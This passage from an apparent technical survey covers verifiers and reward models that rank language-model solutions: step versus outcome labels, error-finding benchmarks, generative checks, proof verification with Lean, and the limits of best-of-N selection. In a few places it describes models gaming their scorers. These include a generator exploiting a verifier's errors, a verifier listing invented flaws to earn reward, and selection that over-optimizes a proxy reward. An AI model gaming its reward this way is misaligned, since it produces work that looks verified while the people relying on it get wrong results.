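Each subject has at most 150 questions, so a gain of a few tenths of a point is less than one question. The verifiers were still useful in physics and chemistry, where solutions contain calculations. Elsewhere, weighted voting was about as accurate as plain voting. Best-of-N relies on the verifier's scores alone, and with mathematical verifiers it did not beat plain voting in any group of subjects outside mathematics.

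Verifiers transfer better to programming. *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (2025) found that verifiers trained on mathematics did about as well at choosing programs as verifiers trained on code, with an average improvement of 4%. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) tested transfer to mathematics by training a verifier on synthetic symbolic puzzles and having it find errors in mathematical solutions. Its F1 score, which combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 4.1 to only 19.2.

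Training a verifier on many subjects recovers much of the performance lost outside mathematics. Zeng and colleagues continued training a mathematical verifier on 84,098 solutions from all 14 subjects. In law, weighting votes by the new verifier improved on plain voting by up to 7.9 points, compared with 1.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. To check that the verifier had not just learned the format of MMLU-Pro, they trained one copy on the mathematics questions alone and another on an equally large random mix of subjects. The mix gave better results, even in mathematics. A version that started from a model specialised in mathematics did worse than the one based on Llama, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to the mathematics model's weaker general knowledge.

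Labels are harder to get outside mathematics. A larger Llama model, given the right answer and detailed definitions of a bad step, marked the first bad step in each solution. Zeng and colleagues checked 90 solutions by hand and agreed with 83% of the "all correct" verdicts and 70% of the others. When the model was not given the answer and definitions, agreement on the "all correct" group dropped to 7%. Verifiers trained on such labels flag errors in many correct solutions. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) reports that one trained on step labels for MMLU-Pro solutions found the first error in 77% of the flawed solutions, but recognised only 36% of the flawless ones.

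Lee and colleagues trained comparable verifiers to score either each step of a solution or only its final answer. The step verifiers were better in mathematics, but the two kinds did equally well across the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, possibly because the step labels were noisy. The most reliable verifier overall wrote out its reasoning before judging the final answer.

Graduate-level science remains difficult even for broadly trained models. In a test of judging correctness, where 1 is a perfect score, *GPRM* (2026), a step verifier with 4 billion parameters, scored 0.71 on MATH, 0.67 on MMLU-Pro and 0.58 on GPQA. Six general-purpose scorers, one of them with 340 billion parameters, scored 0.63 to 0.79 on MATH but only 0.53 to 0.59 on GPQA.

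## Verifiers that judge single steps or write out their reasoning

A verifier trained on final answers learns from one label per solution, which does not show where a failed solution went wrong. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) points out that training also rewards the verifier for approving flawed reasoning when the solution reaches the right number by luck.

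One such solution was to a problem about a man who goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The model correctly answered that he uses 12 masks in two days, but its reasoning included the statement that "there are 2 days in a day". The example comes from *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), the first thorough comparison of labels for final answers with labels for steps.

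### Step labels from people

Uesato and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model and GSM8K problems. Annotators compared each solution with a reference and marked the first major mistake, either a false statement or a step that one would have to undo to reach the right solution. Every step before the mistake was labeled "correct", and the mistake and every step after it were labeled "incorrect". This produced 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions. Because this training set was small, the step verifier started as a copy of the outcome verifier.

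The table shows two error rates in per cent, with 96 candidate solutions per problem. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong final answer. Reasoning error is the share of solutions with a right answer in which people found at least one wrong step.

| Generator's training | How the solution is chosen | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
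| Human-written solutions | Vote weighted by outcome verifier | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Human-written solutions | Vote weighted by step verifier | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Its own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Its own solutions with right answers | Vote weighted by outcome verifier | 16.6 | 12.4 |

Both verifiers helped a great deal, but the step verifier was hardly better than the outcome verifier. Their difference in reasoning error is much smaller than the disagreement between annotators. The step verifier's reasoning error was 0.5% counting only mistakes that both annotators saw, and 6.5% counting all mistakes that either saw. The outcome verifier's was 0.6% and 8.3%. Step labels made by a program that matches intermediate results, as in DIVERSE, gave a final-answer error of 15.9%, slightly worse than using no step labels.

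Although it was trained only on final-answer labels, the outcome verifier partly learned to judge individual steps. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with final-answer labels 77% of the time. Some of the disagreement with final-answer labels is unavoidable, because a correct early step doesn't show whether the solution will fail later. Uesato and colleagues also suspect that recognising a correct step is easier to learn than working out the final answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

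Step labels made a larger difference on harder problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people rate about 800,000 steps in solutions to MATH problems as good, neutral or bad. They released the ratings as the dataset PRM800K, and *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still trains a step verifier on part of it. The training problems included 4,500 of MATH's original test problems, and the remaining 500, kept for testing, are the benchmark MATH500.

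Given 1,860 candidate solutions per problem, the step verifier chose a correct one for 78.2% of these 500 problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome verifier and 69.6% for majority voting. The comparison is not quite fair, because the two verifiers were trained on different solutions, and the annotators had concentrated on wrong solutions that looked convincing. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller verifiers on identical solutions, with labels from their large step verifier instead of the annotators. The verifiers trained on step labels again performed better.

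A likely reason for the difference between GSM8K and MATH is that solutions with right answers contain a wrong step less often on GSM8K. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts check solutions by more recent models. The experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions with right answers and in 18.8% of those for MATH. A right answer on GSM8K therefore almost always means that every step is right, so labelling the steps of such solutions adds little. GSM8K solutions are also shorter, so a failed one has fewer steps where the mistake could be.

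### From step scores to a solution score

Best-of-N needs one number per candidate. If $r_k$ is the probability that step $k$ is correct given that all earlier steps are, the probability that the whole solution is correct is the product

$$P(\text{all } K \text{ steps correct}) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} r_k$$

*Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) uses this rule and gets $r_k$ from the probability of a special token that means "no error". Other methods use the lowest step score, on the grounds that a solution is only as good as its worst step.

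The two rules can rank solutions differently. Ten steps with a score of 0.97 each have a product of 0.74 and a minimum of 0.97. Four steps with scores of 0.99, 0.99, 0.80 and 0.99 have a product of 0.78 and a minimum of 0.80. The product therefore favours the short solution with one doubtful step, while the minimum favours the long one. Multiplying imperfect step scores penalises length, much as the solution probability does. Lightman and colleagues found little difference between the rules in practice. Uesato and colleagues used labels that record whether all steps so far are correct, so the score at the last step already covers the whole solution and neither rule is needed.

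### Step labels from sampled continuations

Human step labels are expensive, and harder problems need more expert annotators. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) introduced a way to produce them automatically. A program cuts a solution off after some step and has a language model, the completer, finish it several times. It then checks how many of the continuations reach the reference answer. With $N$ continuations, of which $m$ succeed, the step gets one of two labels:

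$$\text{soft label} = \frac{m}{N}, \qquad \text{hard label} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m \geq 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } m = 0 \end{cases}$$

Suppose a problem asks for the price of three 20-dollar shirts at a 10% discount, which is 54 dollars. The first step of a solution computes 3 × 20 = 60. The completer continues from there eight times and gets 54 in six cases, so the step's soft label is 0.75 and its hard label is 1. The next step subtracts 10 dollars instead of 10% and gets 50. Seven of eight continuations keep the mistake, but one corrects it and gets 54. The soft label therefore drops to 0.125, while the hard label is still 1 even though the step is wrong.

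The soft label estimates the chance that the completer will reach the right answer from this point. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes the method in the same terms. An ideal outcome verifier also predicts this chance at each token. A final-answer label is in effect a soft label based on a single continuation, the rest of the solution itself. If the completer is the same model as the generator, soft labels therefore estimate the same quantity as final-answer labels, with much less noise.

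A step's validity doesn't depend on which model continues the solution, but its chance of leading to a correct answer does. A valid step can have a low chance of success because it starts an approach the model can't finish, and an invalid step can have a high one because the mistake is easy to notice or doesn't affect the result. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that labels based on the chance of success remain tied to the final answer, even though no one has to annotate the steps.

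Hard labels can even rank a bad step above a flawless one. If the completer succeeds with probability $q$, a step gets a hard label of 1 with probability $1-(1-q)^8$. A flawless step in a difficult problem with $q = 0.05$ would get a 1 in 34% of cases. Ko and colleagues restarted wrong solutions just after a damaging token, and 23% of the new attempts still succeeded. A bad step with that success rate would get a 1 in 88% of cases.

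*Math-Shepherd* nevertheless reports good results with hard labels. It used them because they let a standard language model learn the task with two special tokens. The completer was a 7-billion-parameter model, and the labelled data contained about 170,000 solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. The next table gives accuracy in per cent with 256 candidates per problem. The step verifier scores each solution by its lowest step score.

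| Generator | Benchmark | Majority vote | Outcome verifier | Step verifier | Vote weighted by step verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | GSM8K | 88.0 | 91.8 | 93.2 | 92.4 |
| LLemma-34B | GSM8K | 82.6 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-67B | GSM8K | 88.2 | 92.6 | 93.3 | 92.5 |
| LLaMA2-70B | MATH500 | 39.4 | 40.4 | 44.5 | 45.2 |
| LLemma-34B | MATH500 | 44.2 | 43.7 | 46.0 | 47.3 |
| DeepSeek-67B | MATH500 | 45.4 | 45.3 | 47.0 | 48.1 |

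The step verifier beat the outcome verifier by 0.7 to 1.4 points on GSM8K and by 1.7 to 4.1 points on MATH500. Both were trained on the same solutions, but each step label required eight extra continuations. With the same labelling compute, the outcome verifier could have been trained on many more solutions, so the advantage of step labels is somewhat smaller than the table shows.

To save computation, a later method, OmegaPRM, uses binary search to find the first error in a failed solution. It tests the middle of the solution, then the middle of whichever half must contain the error, and so on, so a 16-step solution takes about four tests instead of 16. This works only if the completer can succeed from every point before the first error and from none after it. The second condition fails when a model recovers from its mistakes.

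### Tests of whether verifiers can find the error

A verifier can choose good solutions without being able to locate the errors in bad ones. Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench to test this ability directly. It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open-weight models to problems from GSM8K, MATH, and the mostly olympiad-level OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The verifier must identify the earliest wrong step or report that there is none. Steps after the first error aren't scored, because it is unclear whether a valid deduction from a false premise is correct.

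The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics, and the reference solutions in front of them. Even so, Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because three of up to five annotators could not agree. Wrong steps behind right answers became more common with difficulty, rising to 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Over the whole benchmark, 521 of the 1,700 solutions with right answers contained a wrong step. (The 15.3% that Lee and colleagues give is the same number as a share of all 3,400 solutions.)

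The table shows F1 scores, here the harmonic mean of the accuracies on flawed and flawless solutions.

| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, prompted | 26.8 | 25.7 | 14.2 | 12.7 |
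| Qwen2.5-72B, prompted | 76.2 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 52.2 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, prompted | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 |
| o1-mini, prompted | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

Training on human step labels raised the average of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 19.9 to 56.5. Math-Shepherd averaged 31.5, and its score on the hardest set was half its score on the easiest. Zheng and colleagues argue that labels from continuations depend on the model that wrote the solutions and may not suit other models' solutions. They add that a wrong step gets a good label when the model still reaches the right answer, which happens most on the hardest problems.

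The verifiers in that comparison differ in more than their labels. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared the sources of labels more directly and found the same order on ProcessBench. Human labels did best with the fewest examples (264,000), followed by labels written by a language model (860,000). Labels from continuations did worst, with the most examples. But when the verifiers chose among candidate solutions (best-of-N), average accuracy was 65.3% with the language model's labels and 64.9% with human labels, so best-of-N results are weak evidence of whether a verifier can find mistakes.

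Two reasoning models that were not trained as verifiers, QwQ-32B-Preview and o1-mini, have the best scores in the table. When checking a solution that used a false identity for the cosine, QwQ-32B-Preview tested the identity at 30 degrees, found that it failed, and correctly identified the step with the error. A verifier that outputs only a number for each step cannot write out such a test.

### Scoring a solution by the probability of "Yes"

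Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, gave trained verifiers that room. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (2025) credits another group, Mahan and colleagues, with a similar proposal at about the same time. In the simplest version, the verifier reads the problem $x$, a candidate $s$ and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" Its score is the probability of the next token being "Yes":

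$$v(x,s) = p(\text{Yes} \mid x, s, \text{question})$$

This is also a language model's output probability, the kind of number that ranked solutions poorly, but it has two advantages over a solution's probability. It is the probability of a statement about correctness, and that statement is a single token, so length and alternative wordings no longer affect it.

The question alone isn't enough, however, because without verifier training, $p(\text{Yes})$ reflects how a text containing such a question would probably continue. Kadavath and colleagues' similar score, P(True), was usually close to 50% when the prompt contained no solved examples. Zhang and colleagues trained the verifier to continue with "Yes" after correct solutions and "No" after wrong ones. Since the next token is the label, next-token training pushes $p(\text{Yes})$ toward the share of correct solutions among the training solutions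 that the verifier cannot tell apart. Zhang and colleagues kept correct and wrong solutions equally common in the training set, so the scores would need adjusting for a generator that is usually wrong.

Apart from where the number is read off, this is the same training that an ordinary scoring verifier gets with cross-entropy. Accordingly, the simple version performed about as well as a scoring verifier or slightly better. The larger gains came from having the verifier write a step-by-step check $c$ before it answers the question. Different checks of one solution can reach different verdicts, so Zhang and colleagues sampled 32 and averaged:

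$$v(x,s) = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{i=1}^{32} p(\text{Yes} \mid x, s, c_i, \text{question})$$

The average estimates the probability of "Yes" over all the checks the verifier might write, just as a majority vote sums over all the solutions a generator might write.

Such a verifier needs written checks to learn from. For GSM8K, Zhang and colleagues had Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro write them, and a program kept those with the right verdict. A guess between "Yes" and "No" is right half the time, so this filter alone would let through many bad checks. The researchers therefore also gave Gemini, but never the verifier, a reference solution that had reached the right answer, which made mistakes easier to spot.

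One problem in the test set involves two streaming services that cost 10 dollars each, with 20% off for buying both. A candidate solution counted only one service. The scoring verifier gave it 0.999, while the verifier that writes checks identified the missing service and gave it 0.0015. Zhang and colleagues chose this example to support their method, but the overall results are consistent with it. With a 9-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 73% for a single solution to 93.4%. The same verifier, trained only on grade-school problems, raised accuracy on MATH500 from 28% to 44.6% with 32 candidates. A scoring verifier needed 6.4 times as many candidates to match the one that writes checks, though that figure leaves out the compute needed to write 32 checks for each candidate.

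Training still mattered for models of that period. Gemini 1.0 Pro, prompted to write 32 checks and vote, judged solutions less well than the much smaller models that Zhang and colleagues had trained on checks it had written. As Cobbe and colleagues had also found, the verifier's judgements improved further when it was also trained on correct solutions, so that it learned to solve problems, but adding too many solutions made its judgements worse.

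Later verifiers write out their reasoning about each step. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes one, GenPRM, which explains its assessment of a step before labelling it. *PRO-Step* applies the same idea to models that retrieve documents, where a step may be logically valid but unsupported by the retrieved text. *StepWiser* (2025) trains its step judge by reinforcement learning, using labels from sampled continuations and final answers. Writing out the reasoning lets the judge use more computation, but a judge trained on such labels still learns to predict whether a solution will succeed and only indirectly learns to recognise valid steps.

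Written reasoning is also slow. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) add an output layer to a model with about 27 billion parameters, so that it gives a probability for each possible location of the first error without generating any text. On ProcessBench, the model had an F1 score of 77.2, compared with 72.2 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a dedicated step verifier, and 68.2 for its base model's next-token probabilities. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested their own model, which is almost four times the size of the dedicated verifier. Their model had no training on step labels, which again suggests that much of the skill at finding errors comes from general ability. Its score is still below the 87.9 that o1-mini averaged in 2024 by reasoning at length.

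Large developers have moved toward judge models that generate text. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, DeepSeek-V4 has no separate scoring model for its reinforcement learning and instead judges responses itself against written criteria. For Kimi K3, a judge writes the criteria and then compares responses in pairs, as in a tournament.

### Training a proof verifier and a generator together

Many math problems ask for a proof and have no final answer to check, so a verifier has to judge the reasoning itself. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained such a verifier alongside a generator, starting from 17,503 contest problems. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs 1 if complete and rigorous, 0.5 if sound with minor gaps, and 0 if fatally flawed. The verifier lists the flaws it finds in a proof, then gives a score $s'$. It earns a reward of $1 - |s' - s|$,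 where $s$ is the mathematicians' score.

This reward depends only on the score, so a verifier could get full reward for giving a flawed proof the right low score while listing flaws that don't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second judge to check whether the listed flaws exist and justify the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by this judge's rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. The same judge was used in training and to produce these ratings, so part of the rise may not reflect better lists of flaws.

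Because the reward uses an absolute difference, a single score gives the verifier's verdict, not its probability that the proof is correct. If a verifier is 60% sure that a proof is perfect and 40% sure that it is fatally flawed, its average reward is 0.6 for a score of 1, 0.5 for a score of 0.5, and 0.4 for a score of 0, so the best choice is 1. Averaging many verdicts on the same proof produces a graded score.

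The generator starts from the trained verifier. It writes a proof and then an assessment of that proof in the verifier's format. Its reward is

$$0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{assessment}}$$

where $R_{\text{proof}}$ is the verifier's score for the proof. $R_{\text{assessment}}$ is high when the generator's own score matches the verifier's and the flaws it lists are real. A generator that writes a worthless proof and admits it can earn 0.24, and one that claims the same proof is perfect earns nothing. Before this training, the generator tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

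As the generator improves, its mistakes become harder to find, so the verifier needs new labelled proofs. Shao and colleagues eventually automated the labelling. The verifier assesses each proof many times, and the second judge checks every flaw it reports. A proof gets the lowest score that enough confirmed assessments support, or a 1 if no assessment finds a real flaw. The resulting labels agreed well with experts' judgments. The procedure's weakness is that if the verifier never notices a certain kind of mistake, proofs containing it get a 1, and the next verifier learns from them to accept it.

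For the hardest contests, the program kept a pool of proofs, assessed each 64 times and had the generator revise the best ones to address the flaws found. It stopped after 16 rounds or when a proof passed all 64 assessments. If each assessment independently has a 5% chance of catching a certain flaw, all 64 will miss it about 4% of the time. If the chance is 20%, they will almost never all miss it. Mathematicians then graded the best proofs. The system solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. These expert-graded results are better evidence than the comparisons in the same work that rely on the system's own verifier.

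### What a learned verifier adds when Lean checks the proof

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every inference. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents it as a remedy for a "trust bottleneck", since no mathematician can personally check every result. Lean's creator explains that a small program called the kernel does the final check, and that others can check an exported proof independently (de Moura (2026), in *Lean*). De Moura's example is a proof by Alexeev and Mixon, who settled a problem with a 1,000-dollar prize and had ChatGPT write the Lean version.

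For candidates written in Lean, the kernel is close to the perfect scorer that best-of-N otherwise lacks. It accepts or rejects each complete proof, so accuracy equals coverage. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes the general point that a program checks a step, whereas a learned step verifier predicts whether the step is right, and a model can learn to exploit the verifier's errors.

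Lean's kernel checks a proof only against its formal statement. A person or a learned verifier has to judge whether that statement means the same as the original problem, which is written in ordinary language. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) trains a model to prove one statement for several candidate answers at once. In its example, both 3 and 6 pass as divisors of 12, because 12 = 3 × 4 and 12 = 6 × 2. If the original problem had asked for the largest divisor of 12 below 12, and the formal statement had left out "largest", Lean would have accepted the wrong answer 3 as well as the correct answer 6.

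Most solutions are also not in Lean. When an attempt to translate one fails, either the solution or the translation may be wrong. *LeanPRM* (2026) instead uses Lean during training to label the steps of proofs. A verifier trained on these labels then checks proofs in ordinary language without translating them. The labels reflect whether a step is valid more closely than labels from sampled continuations do, and they cost less than expert annotation.

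A search for a proof also needs a way to choose between unfinished attempts. Lean can confirm that the steps so far are valid, but a valid step may lead nowhere, so the search needs to estimate each attempt's chance of later success. That chance is a poor substitute for validity when the aim is to find errors. Lean can't check answers to most commonsense questions, such as where people keep their umbrellas, because there is no agreed set of axioms from which to prove them.

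## How verifiers fail and how they compare with voting at equal cost

Where no proof checker applies, a verifier will accept some wrong solutions. The harm depends on how often the generator is right. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. If 200 of 1,000 candidates are correct, it accepts 180 correct and 80 wrong solutions, so 69% of the accepted solutions are correct. On a harder problem where only 20 of 1,000 are correct, it accepts 18 correct and 98 wrong solutions, so only 16% of the accepted solutions are correct. To get back to 69% on the harder problem, the verifier would have to accept only 0.8% of wrong solutions instead of 10%.

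### A ceiling that more candidates cannot raise

Sampling more candidates does not help with this. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the success rate of a program that samples $N$ candidates and returns a random one of those the verifier accepts. If the generator is right with probability $p$, and the verifier accepts a share $\tau$ of correct solutions and a share $f$ of wrong ones, then

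$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{\tau p}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right), \qquad s = \tau p + f(1-p)$$

The fraction is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, and the bracket is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one candidate. Only the bracket depends on $N$. On the problem where 2% of candidates are correct, success rises to 11% with 10 candidates and 16% with 100, then levels off. Coverage is 18% with 10 candidates and 87% with 100.

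Running the verifier several times on each candidate and taking a majority verdict helps if its errors are independent, but they often aren't. Suppose all the false acceptances come from one in eight wrong solutions, which look so plausible that the verifier accepts each of them 80% of the time. A majority over many runs then accepts every correct solution, but it also accepts all of these plausible wrong ones, which raises the false acceptance rate from 10% for a single run to 12.5%. With 20% of candidates correct, the share of accepted solutions that are correct falls from 69% to 67%. Iyengar proves that repeated checks lower the ceiling exactly when they raise false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Language models acting as judges met this condition on MATH500 but not on GPQA. On MATH500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges.

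### Coverage rises while selection levels off

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured the gap between coverage and selection by having Llama-3-8B-Instruct write 10,000 solutions to each of 128 MATH problems. Coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 solutions to 98.44% with 10,000. They also chose answers by majority vote, by best-of-N with a reward model (a scorer trained on human preferences), and by a vote weighted with the reward model's scores. Over the same range, the method that improved most raised its accuracy from 40.50% to 41.41%.

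*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that, as the number of samples grows, the accuracy of plain and weighted voting converges to a limit that depends only on the generator and, for weighted voting, the reward model. A good verifier should do better, because it can pick out a correct solution that appears only once.

Brown and colleagues read 105 GSM8K solutions with correct answers and found valid reasoning, which a verifier could recognise, in over 90% of them, including most of those for problems the model rarely solved. They did not do this check on MATH, where some of the coverage may be luck. Coverage on MATH for Pythia-160M, a very small model, rose from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. The model probably guessed many of those answers, and a verifier that judges reasoning should reject lucky guesses. The reward model was also general-purpose, so the plateau does not show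 how well a verifier trained on the generator's own solutions would do.

A verifier's false acceptances do more harm when problems differ in difficulty. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved MATH problems in 27% of attempts on average. If all problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct solution for 96% of them. Iyengar calculates 61% from the measured success rates, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Extra candidates therefore matter most on problems where few candidates are correct, and false acceptances do the most harm on those same problems.

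Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied the same effect in programming, where the verifier is a set of tests. They sampled solutions until one passed the tests in HumanEval or MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks. They then ran much more extensive tests to find false positives, which are wrong programs that had passed. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program turned decimals into whole numbers and still passed, because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

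Weaker models had a larger share of false positives among their passing programs, which limits how much resampling can help them. A weak model cannot catch up with a strong one, however many attempts it gets, if its passing programs are correct less often than the strong model's first attempts. Several models fell short of GPT-4o for this reason.

In many uses, a wrong answer is also worse than none. If a false positive does $c$ times as much harm as a correct answer does good, an accepted solution is worth returning only when its chance of being correct exceeds $c/(1+c)$. At $c=4$ that is 80%, so a program whose accepted solutions are right 69% of the time should return nothing. At this value of $c$, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was at most five for all four Llama and Code Llama models they plotted, even if computation were free. The models solved easy tasks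 within a few attempts, and further attempts went to hard tasks, where false positives were more common. At lower values of $c$, the best number was much higher for some models, including Code Llama. The ceiling applies to any verifier that accepts wrong solutions, but these numbers come from two sets of programming tasks.

### Why the highest score can be a mistake

Best-of-N returns the candidate with the highest score instead of a random accepted one. With many candidates, its accuracy depends only on how reliable the verifier is at the very top of its range. Consider a problem on which 20% of candidates are correct and a verifier gives one of three scores:

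| Verifier's score | Share of correct candidates | Share of wrong candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0% | 1% |
| 0.90 | 80% | 10% |
| 0.10 | 20% | 89% |

This is a fairly good verifier, with a within-question AUROC of 0.84. Best-of-N raises accuracy from 20% with one candidate to 58% with ten. But accuracy falls to 30% with 100 candidates and 3% with 400, because a larger sample is more likely to include one of the rare wrong solutions that score 0.99. Cobbe and colleagues saw a milder form of this decline with their verifier beyond 400 candidates.

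Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect for reward models in general in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the "gold" measure of quality. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of responses. They then selected responses by the smaller models' scores and tracked how the gold scores changed.

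They measured the strength of selection by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which expresses how far the returned responses differ in distribution from the generator's ordinary ones. For best-of-N, its square root is

$$d = \sqrt{\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}}$$

This grows slowly, from 1.9 at 100 candidates to 2.4 at 1,000 and 3.2 at 60,000. The average gold score, measured from its level without selection, followed

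$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

so it rises at first, peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls, even while the score used for selection keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with up to 1,000 candidates and then tested it with up to 60,000, so it was a real prediction. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, which means that selection could go further before it did harm. More training data also gave better gold scores.

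Noise explains only part of this. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, then on average half of a score's excess over the mean is noise. The highest-scoring response is then worse than its score suggests, but still better on average than one with a lower score. Quality falls only if the scoring errors get worse among the highest scores. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, a model that has learned to score longer answers higher may give its highest scores to answers that are far too long. Their experiments concern preferences among responses to general instructions, so the formula may not apply to correctness in mathematics, but the same kind of failure can occur there.

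### A correction for best-of-N

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse how bad this can get. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the verifier's mean squared error on the generator's ordinary solutions. Best-of-N can return a solution only if it is among the $N$ candidates, so it returns any given solution at most $N$ times as often as the generator writes it. The mean squared error on the returned solutions can therefore be up to $N\varepsilon^2$, and the loss in quality can be about

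$$\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

With $\varepsilon^2 = 0.01$, this term is 0.32 for ten candidates and 1 for a hundred, which is the whole range of a score between 0 and 1. Huang and colleagues prove that some cases are this bad, apart from logarithmic factors. A second term in their bound shrinks as $N$ grows, because more candidates are more likely to include a good one. The best $N$ balances the two terms, but it depends on quantities a user rarely knows.

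Their remedy gives high-scoring solutions more weight without always taking the top one. It aims to return solution $s$ with probability

$$P(s \mid x)\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{v(s)-\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

where $v(s)$ is the verifier's score, $\beta$ is a setting for caution (unrelated to Gao and colleagues' $\beta$), and $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. A program does this by sampling candidates and accepting each with a chance proportional to its weight. In the three-score example, $\beta = 0.1$ gives $\lambda \approx 0.5$. A solution that scores 0.99 then has only 1.2 times the weight of one that scores 0.90, and accuracy is 64% however many candidates are available. Best-of-N never exceeds 59% in this example. A very small $\beta$ would put all the weight on the wrong solutions again. Huang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed $\beta$, the guarantee does not get worse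 as $N$ grows, and that with the right $\beta$ it is the best possible up to a constant factor.

In experiments, the benefit was clear only with a poor reward model. The next table shows the percentage increase in accuracy over the generator alone, with 8,192 candidates per problem. The generator was Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, corrected | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, corrected |
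|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM, 2B | 4.1 | 5.6 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3B | 12.1 | 12.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM, 7B | 13.1 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-N made GSM8K accuracy worse than no selection, and the correction prevented this. Most other differences are within the margin of error, even though Huang and colleagues used the best $\beta$ for each case. They suspect that best-of-N is already close to optimal when solutions are graded only as right or wrong, and that the correction would matter more for finer judgements, such as whether a proof is sound.

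### Calibration of the verifiers themselves

Best-of-N only requires ranking the candidates, but a program needs probabilities to decide whether to answer at all or how many more candidates to sample.

A verifier calibrated on one set of problems may not be calibrated on a harder set. Suppose it is calibrated on data in which half of the solutions are correct. A score of 0.9 is then nine times as common among correct solutions as among wrong ones. If that ratio stays the same on a problem where 20% of candidates are correct, a solution scored 0.9 has a 69% chance of being correct. Where only 2% are correct, a solution with the same score has a 16% chance, as in the opening example.

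Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, found overconfidence of this kind in step verifiers, including Math-Shepherd's. They compared each score for an unfinished solution with the share of sampled continuations that reached the right answer. The scores tended to be too high, especially for weaker generators and the harder AIME problems. One reason is that the verifier has no information about which model will continue the solution.

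Overconfidence is costly when the score determines how many candidates to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then reaching coverage $C$ takes about

$$N = \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}$$

attempts, rounded up. For 95% coverage, that is 5 attempts at $p=0.5$ and 29 at $p=0.1$. If the verifier reports 0.5 when the truth is 0.1, the program stops after 5 attempts, and its coverage is 41%.

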